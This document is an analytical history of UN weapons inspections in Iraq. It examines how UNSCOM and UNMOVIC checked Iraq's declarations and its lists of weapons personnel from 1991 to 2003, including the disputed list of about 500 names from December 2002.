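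UNSCOM used the papers mainly to prepare better questions. In December the United Nations (1995) reported that Iraq's new information had saved a great deal of time on inspections and inquiries abroad. Inspectors had more trouble keeping documents they found themselves. In July 1998 a chief inspector found the air force record of chemical bombs used in the 1980s, but Iraq took it back and kept it.

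### Names from suppliers

Foreign companies' files were the most independent check on Iraq's purchases because Iraq could not easily alter them. An order could show what Iraq had bought and when, and might include the name of the official who placed it. Inspectors could then look for the equipment and ask the official what it was for.

The name on an order often did not show who used the goods. Iraq bought the growth medium through an import office and said the office was acting for the health ministry. For a fermenter destined for Al Hakam, Iraq gave the supplier a false end-user certificate naming a different site under a different organisation. Inspectors who believed the certificate would have looked for the fermenter's operators in the wrong place.

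Suppliers might also prefer not to discuss what they had sold, and UNSCOM had to go through governments, several of which had still not replied by January 1999. Its best results came from comparing company information with Iraqi papers and equipment on site. The farm documents, for instance, contained records of at least $100 million of purchases for Muthanna that Iraq had never declared.

### The destruction of 1991

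Iraq destroyed much of its declared weapons stock in front of inspectors, but it destroyed undeclared weapons in secret, so inspectors needed more witnesses. According to the Iraq Survey Group, Saddam Hussein ordered Kamel in July 1991 to secretly destroy large numbers of these weapons, in response to unexpectedly thorough inspections. Iraq later told UNSCOM that it wanted to get rid of items that would "complicate matters and prolong the process". It did not disclose the destruction until March 1992.

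This unilateral destruction broke Resolution 687 and left UNSCOM without a reliable count. Iraq claimed to have destroyed more than 1,000 R-400 aerial bombs, but inspectors could not count about 500 of them because of their condition. Inspectors recovered no remains of about 50 conventional missile warheads. Iraq said it had also destroyed its documents, but UNSCOM was never able to obtain the order to destroy them.

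The lack of records also allowed Iraq to hide activities by falsifying its totals. It declared that it had destroyed 89 long-range missiles in 1991, but UNSCOM's analysis and later Iraqi admissions showed that the true number was 83. Iraq had added six to conceal undeclared missile tests and its efforts to build its own engines.

UNSCOM had few documents and a lot of wreckage, so it needed people who had taken part to say who gave the order, where the convoys went and how much they carried. Many of these people were soldiers, drivers and guards, who would often have been missing from a list of chemists and engineers. The Iraq Survey Group reported that the army's missile command had hidden missiles and warheads, and that the Special Republican Guard, a security force, had hidden equipment and documents.

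UNSCOM needed the memories of programme staff, but it also needed a way to check them. By 1998 the events were seven years old, and the experts who reviewed the biological programme said that an account based mainly on recollection gave them no confidence that Iraq had eliminated its weapons and agents.

### Checking witnesses against a site

UNSCOM made one such check when it investigated Iraq's missile launchers. In a June 1998 briefing, UNSCOM (1998) explained that Iraq had said where and when it destroyed a group of launchers, and that Iraqi personnel had supported this account in interviews. UNSCOM then looked at aerial pictures of the sites from that time, which showed no destruction under way.

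Iraq changed its story only then, and said it had destroyed the launchers in October 1991. UNSCOM concluded that, for six years until August 1997, Iraq had coached interviewees to support the false version.

The witnesses' agreement did not strengthen the account, because somebody had prepared them. The aerial pictures were better evidence because Iraq had no control over them. They ruled out one place and time but did not show where the launchers had gone, and Iraq gave its new date after it knew that the old one had been disproved. UNSCOM therefore had to verify the October version too.

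Coaching was easier when a minder attended the interviews, because he could report the inspectors' questions and the witness's answers, and the next witness could then arrive with a suitable reply. Minders also affected honest witnesses, who could contradict their government's account only in front of its representative. Inspectors could therefore be fairly sure of an answer that damaged Iraq's case, but they could infer much less from a denial.

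In some meetings officials answered the questions themselves. In March 1998 Iraq sent a delegation led by Lieutenant-General Amer al-Saadi to Vienna to discuss the biological programme with experts from 13 countries. Disarmament Diplomacy's *UNSCOM Report on Iraq BW Programme* (1998) records that he answered most questions about research himself, often superficially, and frequently deflected them. Iraq had not brought enough technical and managerial staff for a full discussion, citing money and personal reasons. Saadi was apparently the same man whom Kamel had linked to the biological programme in 1995. If so, he was a potential witness as well as Iraq's spokesman.

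### The declarations of 1996 and 1997

After Kamel's defection, Iraq had to rewrite its declarations for all three programmes UNSCOM covered. It submitted a new biological declaration in June 1996 and another in September 1997. These documents were useful because Iraq could not easily retract an admission that a site or person had worked on weapons, and inspectors could compare the rest of the account with their other evidence.

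An Iraqi paper, *A Factual Report about Iraq's Implementation of its obligations* (2002), describes how Iraq prepared the 1996 declaration. Iraq gave UNSCOM drafts over several months and revised them in response to its comments. UNSCOM then checked the declaration through inspections and interviews. Iraq presents this as evidence of cooperation, and UNSCOM's comments may well have improved the drafts. But Iraq could also have learned from the comments what UNSCOM knew. If Iraq added a scientist because inspectors had asked about him, his appearance in the final text would confirm very little. To test the declaration properly, the inspectors would have had to keep some names to themselves.

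The experts in Vienna judged the 1997 version incomplete and inadequate. It omitted many sites of the later programme, as well as the Al-Hazen Institute, where Iraq had begun biological weapons research in the 1970s. Iraq dismissed the institute as a total failure unconnected to the later work, a claim the experts found difficult to accept. Without the institute's staff list, they could not easily tell whether anyone had moved from one programme to the other.

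Iraq also described its scientists as inexperienced or even incompetent, yet they had produced usable weapons in a short time. No individual accepted responsibility for starting or coordinating the research. Either the declaration left out more capable people, or it understated the abilities of those it named.

The experts wanted the names of the people involved and considered it vital to know when each had stopped working on biological weapons or moved elsewhere, because the dates would help to establish when the programme had ended. Iraq said it had obliterated the programme in 1991, yet it had kept groups of core technical staff together at Al Hakam, along with equipment and growth medium. The staff's continued presence does not prove that Iraq went on making weapons, but it made Iraq's claim to have ended the programme harder to believe.

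By then Iraq had less reason to produce a better declaration. In 1997 Madeleine Albright, the US secretary of state, said that the United States opposed lifting sanctions automatically once Iraq had disarmed. The Arms Control Association's *Iraq* argues that this removed Iraq's only inducement to cooperate. That may slightly overstate the effect, since other Security Council members favoured easing the sanctions, but the United States could veto any such decision.

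### Links with national intelligence services

UNSCOM needed help from governments to check Iraq's account. The Security Council had required them to assist, and they supplied expert staff, aerial surveillance and information about companies. The difficulty was what they might receive in return, as with the debriefings in Bahrain that David Kay described.

Iraq ordered American inspectors out in November 1997, and in January 1998 it refused an inspection, saying the team contained too many Americans and Britons. The issue became much more damaging at the end of UNSCOM's work. According to the Arms Control Association, news reports and allegations emerged in early 1999 that the United States had used UNSCOM inspections to collect intelligence for its own purposes.

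The allegation went beyond the ordinary exchange of information, in which a government might help with disarmament by telling UNSCOM about a suspect factory. A government that used the inspections to learn about Iraq's leaders or armed forces would be pursuing a purpose that the Security Council never approved. Iraq had its own reasons to discredit the inspectors, and the allegations do not by themselves prove that anyone passed on lists of scientists.

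They still mattered to Iraqi staff, who already had reason to think their names could reach Washington. That worry became more serious after the United States and Britain bombed Iraq in December 1998. UNSCOM needed intelligence to check witnesses' statements, but its contacts with the intelligence services gave witnesses a reason to withhold information.

### What remained open in 1999

UNSCOM was still asking for documents and interviews in its last month of inspections, which began on 17 November 1998 when it resumed work after one of Iraq's refusals to cooperate. The Acronym Institute's text of Richard Butler's December report lists these requests among UNSCOM's four main areas of work.

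UNSCOM's closing report, circulated by the United Nations in January 1999, listed the remaining gaps. UNSCOM could not account for seven Iraqi-built missiles or for more than 500 tonnes of missile fuel. Iraq said it had lost 550 artillery shells filled with mustard agent, and that the agent would have decayed anyway. But inspectors had recovered a dozen similar shells in which the mustard was still 94 to 97% pure. Iraq also had no adequate proof of how much VX it had made in 1990. UNSCOM could not draw up a material balance for biological weapons, because it trusted neither Iraq's figures for what it had acquired or made nor those for what it had used or destroyed.

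The report concentrated on weapons. UNSCOM had drawn up its list of priority issues in June 1998 by looking for unaccounted-for weapons and setting aside matters such as research and the full extent of production capacity. This was a sensible way to look for the most immediate danger, but it left open much of what Iraq had to disclose about know-how, which is held mostly by a programme's staff.

On 30 January 1999 the Security Council agreed to set up panels to review its policy on Iraq, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Diplomatic Attempts Begin to Resuscitate Iraq-UN Cooperation* (1999). Celso Amorim, Brazil's ambassador, chaired the disarmament panel. UNSCOM and the IAEA both emphasised to the panel that there were significant gaps, according to the Arms Control Association.

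The Amorim panel reported at the end of March 1999 that "the bulk of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes has been eliminated", but that important issues remained. It favoured less intrusive inspections and wanted disarmament work to continue, according to IPS's *Disarmament Report Gives Push to Monitoring Work* (1999). UNSCOM and the panel disagreed more about how much the gaps mattered than about the facts. A missing warhead might have been hidden or might reflect bad bookkeeping in 1991, and the evidence often fitted both explanations.

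The panel also warned that if inspectors stayed out of Iraq, their assessments would become less reliable. Staff records were especially likely to go out of date, since people change jobs, retire and die. UNMOVIC combined UNSCOM's archive with new information in a database of about a million entries, but until November 2002 its inspectors could not go to an Iraqi laboratory and ask who still worked there.

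## December 2002 and January 2003: the list of about 500 names and why it was called inadequate

On 8 November 2002, nearly three weeks before inspections resumed, the Security Council gave the inspectors the explicit right to require Iraq to name the people who had worked on its weapons. They had had no such explicit right in the 1990s. UNMOVIC used it in December, and Iraq delivered a list of just over 500 names sixteen days later. On 9 January, Blix told the Council that the response was inadequate.

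### The personnel clause in resolution 1441

The Security Council adopted resolution 1441 unanimously. Paragraph 7 entitles UNMOVIC and the IAEA to obtain from Iraq the names of "all personnel currently and formerly associated with" its chemical, biological, nuclear and ballistic missile programmes and "the associated research, development, and production facilities" (United Nations, *Security Council Holds Iraq in 'Material Breach' of Disarmament Obligations*, 2002).

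Taken literally, this wording is very broad. "All personnel" sets no lower limit on rank, and the mention of facilities extends the list to anyone who worked at a weapons plant, even a cleaner at Muthanna. The clause also does not repeat the 150 km limit, so it could cover people who worked only on missiles that Iraq was allowed to have.

The word "currently" raised a different problem. Iraq maintained that it had not designed, made or stored any forbidden weapons since the inspectors left in 1998, so by its own account it had no current weapons staff to name. If a list named no current staff, the inspectors could not tell from the list alone whether Iraq had none or was hiding them.

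Paragraph 3 of the resolution gave Iraq 30 days to submit a new declaration of its programmes, but paragraph 7 set no deadline for the names, which Iraq had to supply when the inspectors asked. Under paragraph 4, false statements or omissions in Iraq's declarations, together with a failure to cooperate fully, would be a "further material breach", a finding that could help to justify war. The resolution does not specify whether a list supplied later would count as one of those declarations, but a list that named too few people could still count as a failure to cooperate.

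Iraq had agreed by 13 November to "deal with" the resolution. Ten days later its foreign minister wrote to the UN that parts of it were inconsistent with international law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq-Kuwait* (2003).

### The request of 12 December

Blix told Iraqi officials in Baghdad in November that he would ask for names. *Notes for briefing the Security Council regarding inspections in Iraq* (Blix, 2002) reports that Iraq left names out of several chapters of its 7 December declaration, explicitly because it expected a separate request for them.

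Most of the weapons material in the declaration was old. The biological part was essentially a rearranged version of the September 1997 declaration, and the chemical and missile parts drew on declarations from 1996. Iraq left the names out of the declaration, where paragraph 4 clearly penalised omissions, and supplied them later in a document whose status was less certain. That may have been deliberate, or officials who expected to supply a list within a few weeks may simply not have wanted to prepare it twice.

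Blix sent the formal request on 12 December to General Amir al-Saadi, the presidential adviser who was his main Iraqi contact. Hussein Kamel's evidence suggested that Saadi had worked on the biological programme himself, in which case Blix was asking him to name former colleagues. Blix wanted the names by the end of the year, and the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported on 14 December that Baghdad had two weeks to provide them.

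Blix asked for less than the resolution allowed. He suggested that Iraq proceed "in pyramid fashion", starting with the leaders of each programme and working down through managers, scientists and engineers to technicians. Iraq could leave out "the basic layer of workers". This was sensible, because listing cleaners and porters would have taken a long time and helped the inspectors very little.

But Hiro Ueki, the inspectors' spokesman in Baghdad, did not mention technicians when reporters asked him on 17 December how far down the list should go. He said it should run "from the top down to the level of scientists and engineers", according to an AFP report in Dawn. A large production plant may employ many more technicians than scientists, so an Iraqi official who followed Ueki's description could have produced a much shorter list than one who followed Blix's. The formal request presumably carried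 more weight than a remark to the press, but with two such descriptions, people could easily disagree about what a complete list was.

Blix's wording was somewhat ambiguous. To "proceed" in pyramid fashion could mean that Iraq should stop above the basic workers, or that it should send the senior names first and the others later. A rebuttal of the American case on the discussion list of the Campaign Against Sanctions on Iraq (CASI) argued for the second reading, that Blix had invited Iraq to supply names in stages. That reading could excuse a first instalment containing only senior people, but it fits poorly with the deadline, because Blix had asked for the names by the end of the year and did not describe a later round.

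### The delivery and the published totals

The National Monitoring Directorate delivered the list in Baghdad on 28 December, three days before the deadline. In a statement that day, published by the IAEA (2002), Ueki said it contained "over 500 names in the chemical, biological, nuclear and missile areas". He did not say how many names were in each area.

Blix gave the numbers for UNMOVIC's three fields on 9 January, and they add up to 393. On 27 January he rounded this to "some 400". The figure of about 500 also includes the nuclear staff, whom the IAEA dealt with, though some later accounts treated the two figures as rival counts of the same thing. The difference of about 100 is a rough count of the nuclear staff.

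| Field | Names on the list of 28 December 2002 |
|---|---|
| Chemical | 117 |
| Biological | 120 |
| Missile | 156 |
| UNMOVIC's three fields together | 393 |
| Nuclear (by subtraction) | at least 108 |
| All four fields | over 500 |

The nuclear figure is an estimate, because Ueki gave his total on the day the list arrived and may have relied on a quick count.

Iraq listed slightly more people for its biological programme than for its chemical one, although the chemical programme had been far larger. By Iraq's own account, its forces had used 19,500 chemical bombs in the war with Iran, while its biological programme had begun with ten people and filled 166 bombs. If Iraq had listed everyone down to the technicians, the chemical section should have been much longer than the biological one. Their similar lengths suggest that Iraq listed only senior people from each programme.

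### The IAEA's view of the nuclear names

The IAEA was less critical than UNMOVIC. Its report *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq* (2003) stated that by 14 February the nuclear list included the "higher-level key scientists known to the IAEA", though the agency still planned to ask about lower-ranking people whose work might matter. By then Iraq had extended the list to more than 300 people at the agency's request, so the December version may have lacked some of the key scientists.

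The IAEA could accept the extended nuclear list as a reasonable account of the senior staff because it had Iraq's own nuclear files from 1991 and already knew whom to look for. By numbers alone, the nuclear list looks worse than the others. David Kay had told the US Senate in 1991 that about 7,000 scientists had been involved in the nuclear programme. If he was right, even the extended list named only about 4% of them.

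The IAEA also wanted the names for a narrower purpose, which was to find out whether Iraq had revived its nuclear programme since December 1998. By then the agency had concluded that it had neutralised the past programme and that no disarmament questions remained open. In a report to the Council on 9 January, it said its first priority had been to re-establish what it knew, including where the key technical personnel were. A list of a few hundred senior staff and their current workplaces would provide much of that information.

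UNMOVIC had more use for junior staff. It was still trying to establish how much anthrax and VX Iraq had made and whether Iraq had destroyed it all. A technician who had run a fermenter or emptied a tank might know more about this than the head of the programme.

### Names missing from Iraq's own declarations

In his January briefing, *Notes for Briefing the Security Council*, Blix (2003) said the list did not include everyone whom Iraq had named in its earlier full, final and complete declarations. It also left out many people whom UNSCOM knew from interviews and Iraqi documents to have taken part in the weapons programmes. He concluded that Iraq had not made "a serious effort" to respond and said he would ask for more information.

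The first complaint is the more damaging because Iraq could not easily dispute the evidence, which came from its own declarations in the 1990s. If Iraq left out a chemist named in an inspector's record, it could reply that the inspectors had confused him with someone else or misunderstood his job. That reply is harder to make about someone Iraq had itself declared. The declarations also gave inspectors a good test of whether the list was complete, which they rarely have.

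Some of the omissions may have innocent explanations. The old declarations may have mentioned people too junior for Blix's pyramid, such as a worker who had helped to bury bombs. Iraq may also have left out people who had died or emigrated, although the words "formerly associated" would normally cover them. Blix did not tell the Council how many declared names were missing or what those people had done, so his briefing shows that the list had gaps but not how serious they were. Five missing technicians would suggest careless work, but the absence of most of the anthrax production staff would be much more serious.

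Blix also said that a fuller list could bring "a measure of support" to Iraq's claim that its programmes had ended, if it showed that the staff had moved to other work. An Iraqi government that was telling the truth therefore had a reason to name them. The list would still have been modest evidence, since Blix had told the Council in December that a list of people could not create confidence without documents or other support.

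### About 400 names against 3,500

On 27 January Blix compared the 400 names Iraq had provided with the more than 3,500 people whom UNSCOM had interviewed or knew about from documents and other sources. The exact figure for the three fields was 393, equal to about 11% of 3,500.

The comparison is alarming but not quite fair, because the two counts probably cover different roles. Blix had asked Iraq to select people by rank. UNSCOM had collected names from wherever it could find them, and had good reasons to record low-ranking people. To investigate the secret destruction of 1991, for example, it needed the names of soldiers, drivers and guards. Its record may also have listed some people twice, because Arabic names can be spelled several ways in English.

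Such differences would have to be very large to explain the whole gap. For 393 names to be complete under Blix's guidance, about 3,100 of UNSCOM's 3,500, or 89%, would have to be basic workers, duplicates or mistakes. If half of UNSCOM's names fell outside the guidance, the Iraqi list would cover only about 22% of the rest, and if three quarters did, about 45%. These figures favour Iraq because they assume that everyone on its list was also in UNSCOM's record and within the guidance.

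However, UNSCOM could record only the people it had come across, so the total number of programme staff of all ranks was probably above 3,500. The 11% therefore does not measure what share of all weapons staff Iraq named.

Blix did not publish how many of Iraq's 393 names were new to the inspectors. That number would have been more useful than the total, because even a long list would have given UNMOVIC no new witnesses if it only repeated UNSCOM's records. Most of the public argument concerned the size of the list.

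### Iraq's account

On 2 January Hossam Mohammed Amin, the head of the National Monitoring Directorate, explained the list at a press conference. According to Ridolfo (2003) in *Iraq Report*, a Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty bulletin, Amin said that it would let inspectors check that the scientists no longer worked in their old specialities, and interview some of them to clear up "alleged gaps". These are almost exactly the two reasons Blix gave the Council, so Amin, who was in charge of delivering the list, seems to have understood its purpose.

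Four days later, in his Army Day speech, Saddam Hussein listed the collection of scientists' names among activities that he said were all or mostly "purely intelligence work". He had some grounds for suspicion because UNSCOM had had links with Western intelligence services, but the Security Council had now expressly authorised the inspectors to collect the names. Blix rejected the charge on 9 January, saying that UNMOVIC wanted to verify that people with weapons skills were in peaceful employment.

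Iraq gave its fullest defence of the list on 19 February, when its ambassador to the UN, Mohammed Aldouri, and its foreign minister, Naji Sabri, replied to an American speech. In their *Letter from Iraq to the UN Secretary-General* (Aldouri and Sabri, 2003), they said the list matched the organisational chart of "the persons in charge of previous programmes" that Blix had required. They also said that Iraq had supplied further names when Blix asked for them, and that UNSCOM's names included porters, gardeners, guards, cleaners and servants who had not been in charge of anything.

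This account fits the numbers by field, which also look like a selection of senior people. It is also plausible that UNSCOM's record included some guards and porters. But Blix had asked for scientists, engineers and technicians as well as the people in charge, and in a large programme most of those staff would not have been in charge of anything. The letter defends a narrower list than the one he requested. Its reference to gardeners also does not answer his other complaint, that Iraq had omitted people it had previously declared.

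The letter adds that UNMOVIC already had UNSCOM's names and could meet any of those people at any time. That was a fair point about witnesses the inspectors already knew, but an independent list could also confirm or correct the inspectors' information and add people they had never heard of. If Iraqi officials thought UNMOVIC was asking for names it already had, though, they may have seen little reason to put much effort into the list.

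### How Washington and London read the shortfall

According to PBS (2002), the United States declared Iraq in material breach on 19 December because of alleged inaccuracies in Iraq's declaration. The list arrived nine days later and became additional evidence for a conclusion the United States had already reached.

Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, cited the list in his speech to the Security Council on 5 February. He said that Iraq was "trying to hide people" as well as materials (Powell, 2003, *U.S. Secretary of State Colin Powell Addresses the U.N. Security Council*). He also said that Iraq had failed to provide a comprehensive list of scientists, and that the list it gave was out of date and had only about 500 names, compared with about 3,500 that UNSCOM had put together.

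Powell may have compared two counts that covered different programmes. If his 500 was Ueki's total, it included nuclear staff, while Blix's 3,500 covered only the chemical, biological and missile programmes. Leaving out the nuclear names would have lowered the ratio from 14% to 11% and made the American case slightly stronger. Alternatively, Powell may have started with Blix's 400 and added the 80 or so names that Iraq supplied in January.

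Powell's description of the list as one of "scientists" is more misleading. The resolution covers "all personnel", and Blix had asked for managers and technicians too. The UN News headline *Iraq gives UN list of scientists involved in producing weapons* used the same word. Someone who hears that Iraq named 500 scientists and UNSCOM knew of 3,500 is likely to assume that 3,000 scientists were missing. Blix's briefings don't support this, because he never said how many of the 3,500 were scientists.

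Powell did not explain what made the list out of date. He may have meant that it gave old jobs and workplaces, which would have been a serious fault, since UNMOVIC wanted to know where people worked at the time. If he meant that it left out people from current weapons programmes, he was assuming that such programmes existed, which the inspectors were still trying to determine.

To support the charge that Iraq was hiding people, he cited unnamed human sources. He said that Iraqi officials had issued a false death certificate for one scientist and sent him into hiding, and that Iraq had put a dozen experts under house arrest in one of Saddam Hussein's guest houses. Aldouri and Sabri called these claims "pure lies" and challenged him to name the scientist. If true, the claims would be strong evidence that Iraq was hiding particular people, but they would account for very few of the missing names.

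Britain had co-sponsored resolution 1441, but its foreign secretary, Jack Straw, spoke more cautiously in early January. According to Ridolfo, he told the Financial Times that the inspections should continue as long as there was "no further material breach" and the inspectors could work unimpeded. UNMOVIC had received the list more than a week before the newspaper published his remarks, so he evidently did not regard it as a breach in itself. However, he spoke before Blix publicly criticised the list and may not have known how short it was.

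The later report of Britain's Iraq Inquiry also gives the request little space. One part of it, *Development of UK strategy and options, November 2002 to January 2003*, summarises Blix's December briefing, mentioning the names in the same sentence as his request for legislation against weapons work.

### Concealment, a narrow definition, haste or fear

By the end of January, several explanations fitted at least some of the evidence, and more than one could be true. An official told to hide a few people could also have used a narrow definition and worked in a hurry.

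Many of the people missing from the list were already known to the inspectors, and some had appeared in Iraq's own declarations. Omitting them could not hide them, and it drew attention to the list. A careful plan to deceive UNMOVIC would probably have left out only names the inspectors did not already have. Concealment was still the obvious suspicion after Iraq's long denial of its biological programme. Iraq also had a possible motive, since a technician might contradict its account of how much VX or anthrax it had made.

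That does not rule out concealment, because Iraq may also have left out people the inspectors did not know about. Sorting the known omissions by workplace, speciality and year would have been a better test. Concealment would be the more likely explanation if the missing people came mostly from one production unit or had worked on VX in 1990, while a narrow definition would better explain the gap if they were mostly junior staff spread across all the programmes. UNMOVIC had the names to make this comparison, but Blix's briefings give only totals.

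The narrow definition is the best-supported explanation of the numbers. Iraq said it had listed the people in charge, and the similar totals for very different programmes are consistent with that. Ueki's remark about scientists and engineers shows that even the inspectors did not always describe the request the same way. But a list of people in charge did not satisfy Blix's request, which somebody in Baghdad chose to read narrowly. Iraq could have asked UNMOVIC what it meant, or sent the senior names with a note that more would follow.

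Haste is a weaker explanation, because Iraq already had names on file. Copying them from the declarations of 1996 and 1997 should have taken a few days. In a press briefing transcribed by the IAEA (2002), Blix accepted that nobody could write a 10,000-page declaration in a month without reusing old material, and Iraq needed to reuse old material for the list too. It had known since November that the request was coming, and Amin had said that Baghdad was already drawing up the list before Blix asked for it. Sixteen days was still a short time in which to trace thousands of former employees, and the National Monitoring Directorate was also escorting inspectors to sites almost every day. Those pressures could excuse leaving out a technician who had changed jobs three times, but hardly people Iraq had already named.

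Fear for the people named is harder to assess. Iraq had complained since 1991 that the inspectors' files exposed its scientists to foreign intelligence services. Paragraph 5 of resolution 1441 gave it a new reason to worry by allowing UNMOVIC and the IAEA to interview people outside Iraq and to help their families leave with them. Blix said that he would not take anyone abroad without their consent, but anyone on the list might still choose to defect. A government could fear this because it had something to hide or because it thought a defector might make false claims.

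The scientists may have been more afraid of their own government. Powell said that in early December Saddam Hussein had them warned of serious consequences for themselves and their families if they revealed sensitive information, and that they had to sign papers acknowledging that disclosure was punishable by death. Outsiders could not check this at the time. If it was true, many people would have wanted to stay off the list, and the officials who compiled it would have had reason to include as few as possible. After the list was submitted, Saddam Hussein described collecting names as intelligence work, which is unlikely to have encouraged the officials to add more. Fear explains the omission of unfamiliar names better than the omission of people Iraq had already declared, because the UN had had their names since the 1990s.

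The evidence available at the time best supported Blix's judgement that Iraq had made too little effort. He did not claim that it had left people out to protect a hidden programme. A narrow reading of the request could explain much of the shortfall, but the list also left out names that Iraq had itself declared, which showed that Iraq either had not checked the list against its own papers or had not cared about the result. The Council could not tell from either finding whether Iraq still had weapons. When Blix raised the matter in Baghdad on 19 and 20 January, Iraq promised to supplement the list, and within a week it had supplied about 80 more names.

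## January to March 2003: later lists, site findings and the checks made on them

In January Iraq added about 80 names, bringing its total for the chemical, biological and missile programmes to about 470. By the time the inspectors left in March, it had supplied well over a thousand. Many of the newly named people worked on Iraq's current missile projects, and others had helped to destroy weapons in 1991.

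UNMOVIC checked these lists against its own records and found that Iraq had still named far too few people from its old chemical programme. UNMOVIC also wanted to know where weapons staff had worked since 1998, but most of the lists stopped in 1991.

### What Iraq added to the December list

| When Iraq supplied the names | Number | Whom they covered |
|---|---|---|
| By 27 January | about 80 | Chemical, biological or missile staff, with no published breakdown by field |
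| During February | "many", in Blix's word | People who took part in the unilateral destruction of 1991 |
| By 6 March | 685 | People in current missile programmes |
| After 14 February | 430 in all | Key technical staff of the past nuclear programme, with their current workplaces |
| 14 March | 183 | Additional people from the past chemical programme |

Few of the 80 January names can have come from the chemical programme. Iraq had named 117 chemical staff in December, and on 6 March UNMOVIC put the total at fewer than 132, so Iraq had added at most 14 in ten weeks. Many of the 80 may have been missile staff. According to UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003), by the end of February Iraq had extended its missile list and said it was ready to extend those for the other fields.

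The additions only modestly improved Iraq's coverage of its past programmes. The 393 names from December, 80 from January and 183 from March total 656, or about 19% of the more than 3,500 people in the inspectors' record, up from 11% in December. This total excludes the participants in the 1991 destruction and the 685 current missile staff, some of whom had probably worked on the older missiles too. The comparison has the same weakness as the December one, because Iraq's lists and the inspectors' record probably cover different roles.

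The published counts of the lists look inconsistent. On 6 March UNMOVIC wrote that Iraq had submitted names on four occasions. Arms Control Today's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* (2003), which draws on UNMOVIC's report of 30 May, gives a total of 31 lists, five of them naming people who had handled or destroyed forbidden materials. If each of the four submissions had contained only one list, Iraq would have had to deliver the other 27 in the twelve days before the inspectors left.

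The two figures more likely count different things. Iraq could hand over several lists at once, and its February material alone consisted of lists for three fields. The December list, the January names, the missile staff and the destruction lists make four deliveries if UNMOVIC counted each of them once. This is a guess, because Iraq sent the destruction lists over the course of February, possibly in batches. The number of lists is a poor measure of how open Iraq had become, since 31 short lists could contain fewer names than one long one.

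### The 685 missile staff

The list of current missile staff was more than four times as long as Iraq's December list for its past missile programme, and longer than the December lists for all three of UNMOVIC's fields combined. Iraq could evidently produce a long list of technical staff when it wanted to.

Iraq could name the people on its missile list without admitting to a violation, because it had declared the new missiles itself and maintained that they stayed within the 150 km limit. If it had listed current chemical weapons staff, it would have been admitting to a banned programme. The missile list weakens the excuse that Iraq could not trace so many people in the time available, but it does not show that Iraq was equally open about forbidden work.

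While Iraq was supplying the names, UNMOVIC judged that the Al Samoud 2, a missile Iraq called legal, was proscribed. Iraq had tested it to 183 km, and in February a panel of international experts concluded that every version could exceed the range limit. UNMOVIC told Iraq to destroy the missiles, and Iraq began on 1 March. If resolution 1441 had required names only from forbidden projects, Iraq could have left out the missile's engineers until the experts ruled. The resolution covered ballistic missile programmes without mentioning range, so it applied to these engineers even before the ruling.

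The inspectors could also use the names to trace suppliers. UNMOVIC had found almost 500 missile imports for which Iraq had not properly identified the supplier, compared with about 70 in the chemical field and 40 in the biological one. Iraq often gave the source as the "local market" when the item had clearly come from abroad. An engineer who had fitted an imported gyroscope might know which company had sold it.

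The 685 names Iraq had provided still left some gaps. Inspectors found an undeclared drone with a wingspan of 7.45 metres, and UNMOVIC asked Iraq to name the Iraqi and foreign organisations and people involved in its drone projects.

### The chemical staff at Muthanna

UNMOVIC made its most precise check on the names of chemical weapons personnel. By 6 March Iraq had listed fewer than 132 people as having worked in the entire chemical weapons programme, describing them as "experts, specialists, and technicians". UNMOVIC's databases showed more than 325 people at the Muthanna State Establishment alone who had done research related to chemical weapons or held responsible positions in producing the agents.

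This comparison is much fairer to Iraq than Blix's earlier one between 400 names and 3,500. Iraq had objected that the inspectors were counting porters, gardeners and cleaners, but such staff did no weapons research and held no responsible production posts. Iraq described its list as including technicians, so it could not argue that the list named only the heads of the programme. UNMOVIC also counted people at only one site, whereas Iraq claimed that its list covered every site.

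UNMOVIC may have entered a few people twice under different spellings, or listed some in more senior roles than they had held. It published the total without the names, so outsiders could not check. But these mistakes would have to affect about 60% of its entries to bring the Muthanna figure down to the total on Iraq's list, and even then the two would be consistent only if everyone on Iraq's list had worked at Muthanna.

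On 14 March Iraq supplied 183 more chemical names. The inspectors announced them the next day in a statement published by the IAEA, which repeats the figures of 132 and 325 but does not add the new names to the old ones. The sum is simple:

- "Fewer than 132" means at most 131 people. With the 183 additions, Iraq had named at most 314.
- "Over 325" means at least 326 people.
- Iraq's total for the whole programme was therefore at least 12 short of UNMOVIC's figure for one part of the staff at one site.

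A gap of 12 is the best case for Iraq, because it assumes that all 314 people had worked at Muthanna, in research or in responsible production posts, and were in UNMOVIC's databases. Iraq had admitted in the 1990s that it had also worked on chemical weapons at other sites, so a list for the whole programme should have included people from those sites. If a third of the 314 had worked elsewhere or in other roles, Iraq would have named about 210 of the Muthanna group and left out more than 115.

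The new list was still a large improvement. Iraq named more chemical staff in it than in the previous eleven weeks, and the maximum share of the Muthanna group it could have named rose from 40% to 96%. As with the December list, the inspectors did not announce how many of the names were new to them.

The timing suggests that a specific complaint drew more names from Iraq than a general one. After Blix's general criticism in January, Iraq added about 80 names across three fields. UNMOVIC set out the Muthanna comparison in its working document of 6 March, which it declassified for Council members. Eight days later Iraq supplied 183 names in the chemical field. It may already have been preparing them, since it had offered in February to extend its lists. According to the Iraq Inquiry, UNMOVIC told the British ambassador to the UN on 11 March that Iraq was willing to provide more names "in particular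 areas on request".

That offer was helpful, but the inspectors had to work out which areas were missing, and they could not ask about laboratories they did not know existed.

By publishing the figure, UNMOVIC also told Iraq roughly how many names a list needed to look complete. But it withheld the names, so it could still have tested the new list by counting how many of those names Iraq had supplied without prompting. It had very little time to do this in Iraq, because inspections ended three days after the list arrived.

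### Employment records from 1998 onward

UNMOVIC asked Iraq for the names of everyone who had been associated with the proscribed programmes and for their employment records from 1998 onwards, which covered the four years when no inspectors were in the country. It wanted the records because even a complete and accurate list of Muthanna's staff in 1990 would not have shown whether Iraq was making chemical weapons in 2002.

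The years after 1998 were especially hard to investigate because Iraq declared no forbidden activity for that period, so UNMOVIC had no declared weapon or production plant to start from in any field. UNMOVIC compared this to the situation with the nuclear and biological programmes in 1991.

Four years would have been enough time to build a large weapons plant. UNMOVIC pointed out that Iraq had built most of its Muthanna complex in about three years, and had taken only two to build Al Hakam and produce more than 27,000 litres of biological agent there. A plant of that size would be easy to see but could pass for a civilian one, as Al Hakam had until 1995.

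Employment records could help inspectors detect a new weapons programme, because it would probably need some of the old staff. The records would show, year by year, whether those people had moved to peaceful work, which Blix had hoped to learn from the December list. If the same unfamiliar workplace appeared in several people's records, it would be an especially good lead, because it might be a site that Iraq had not declared.

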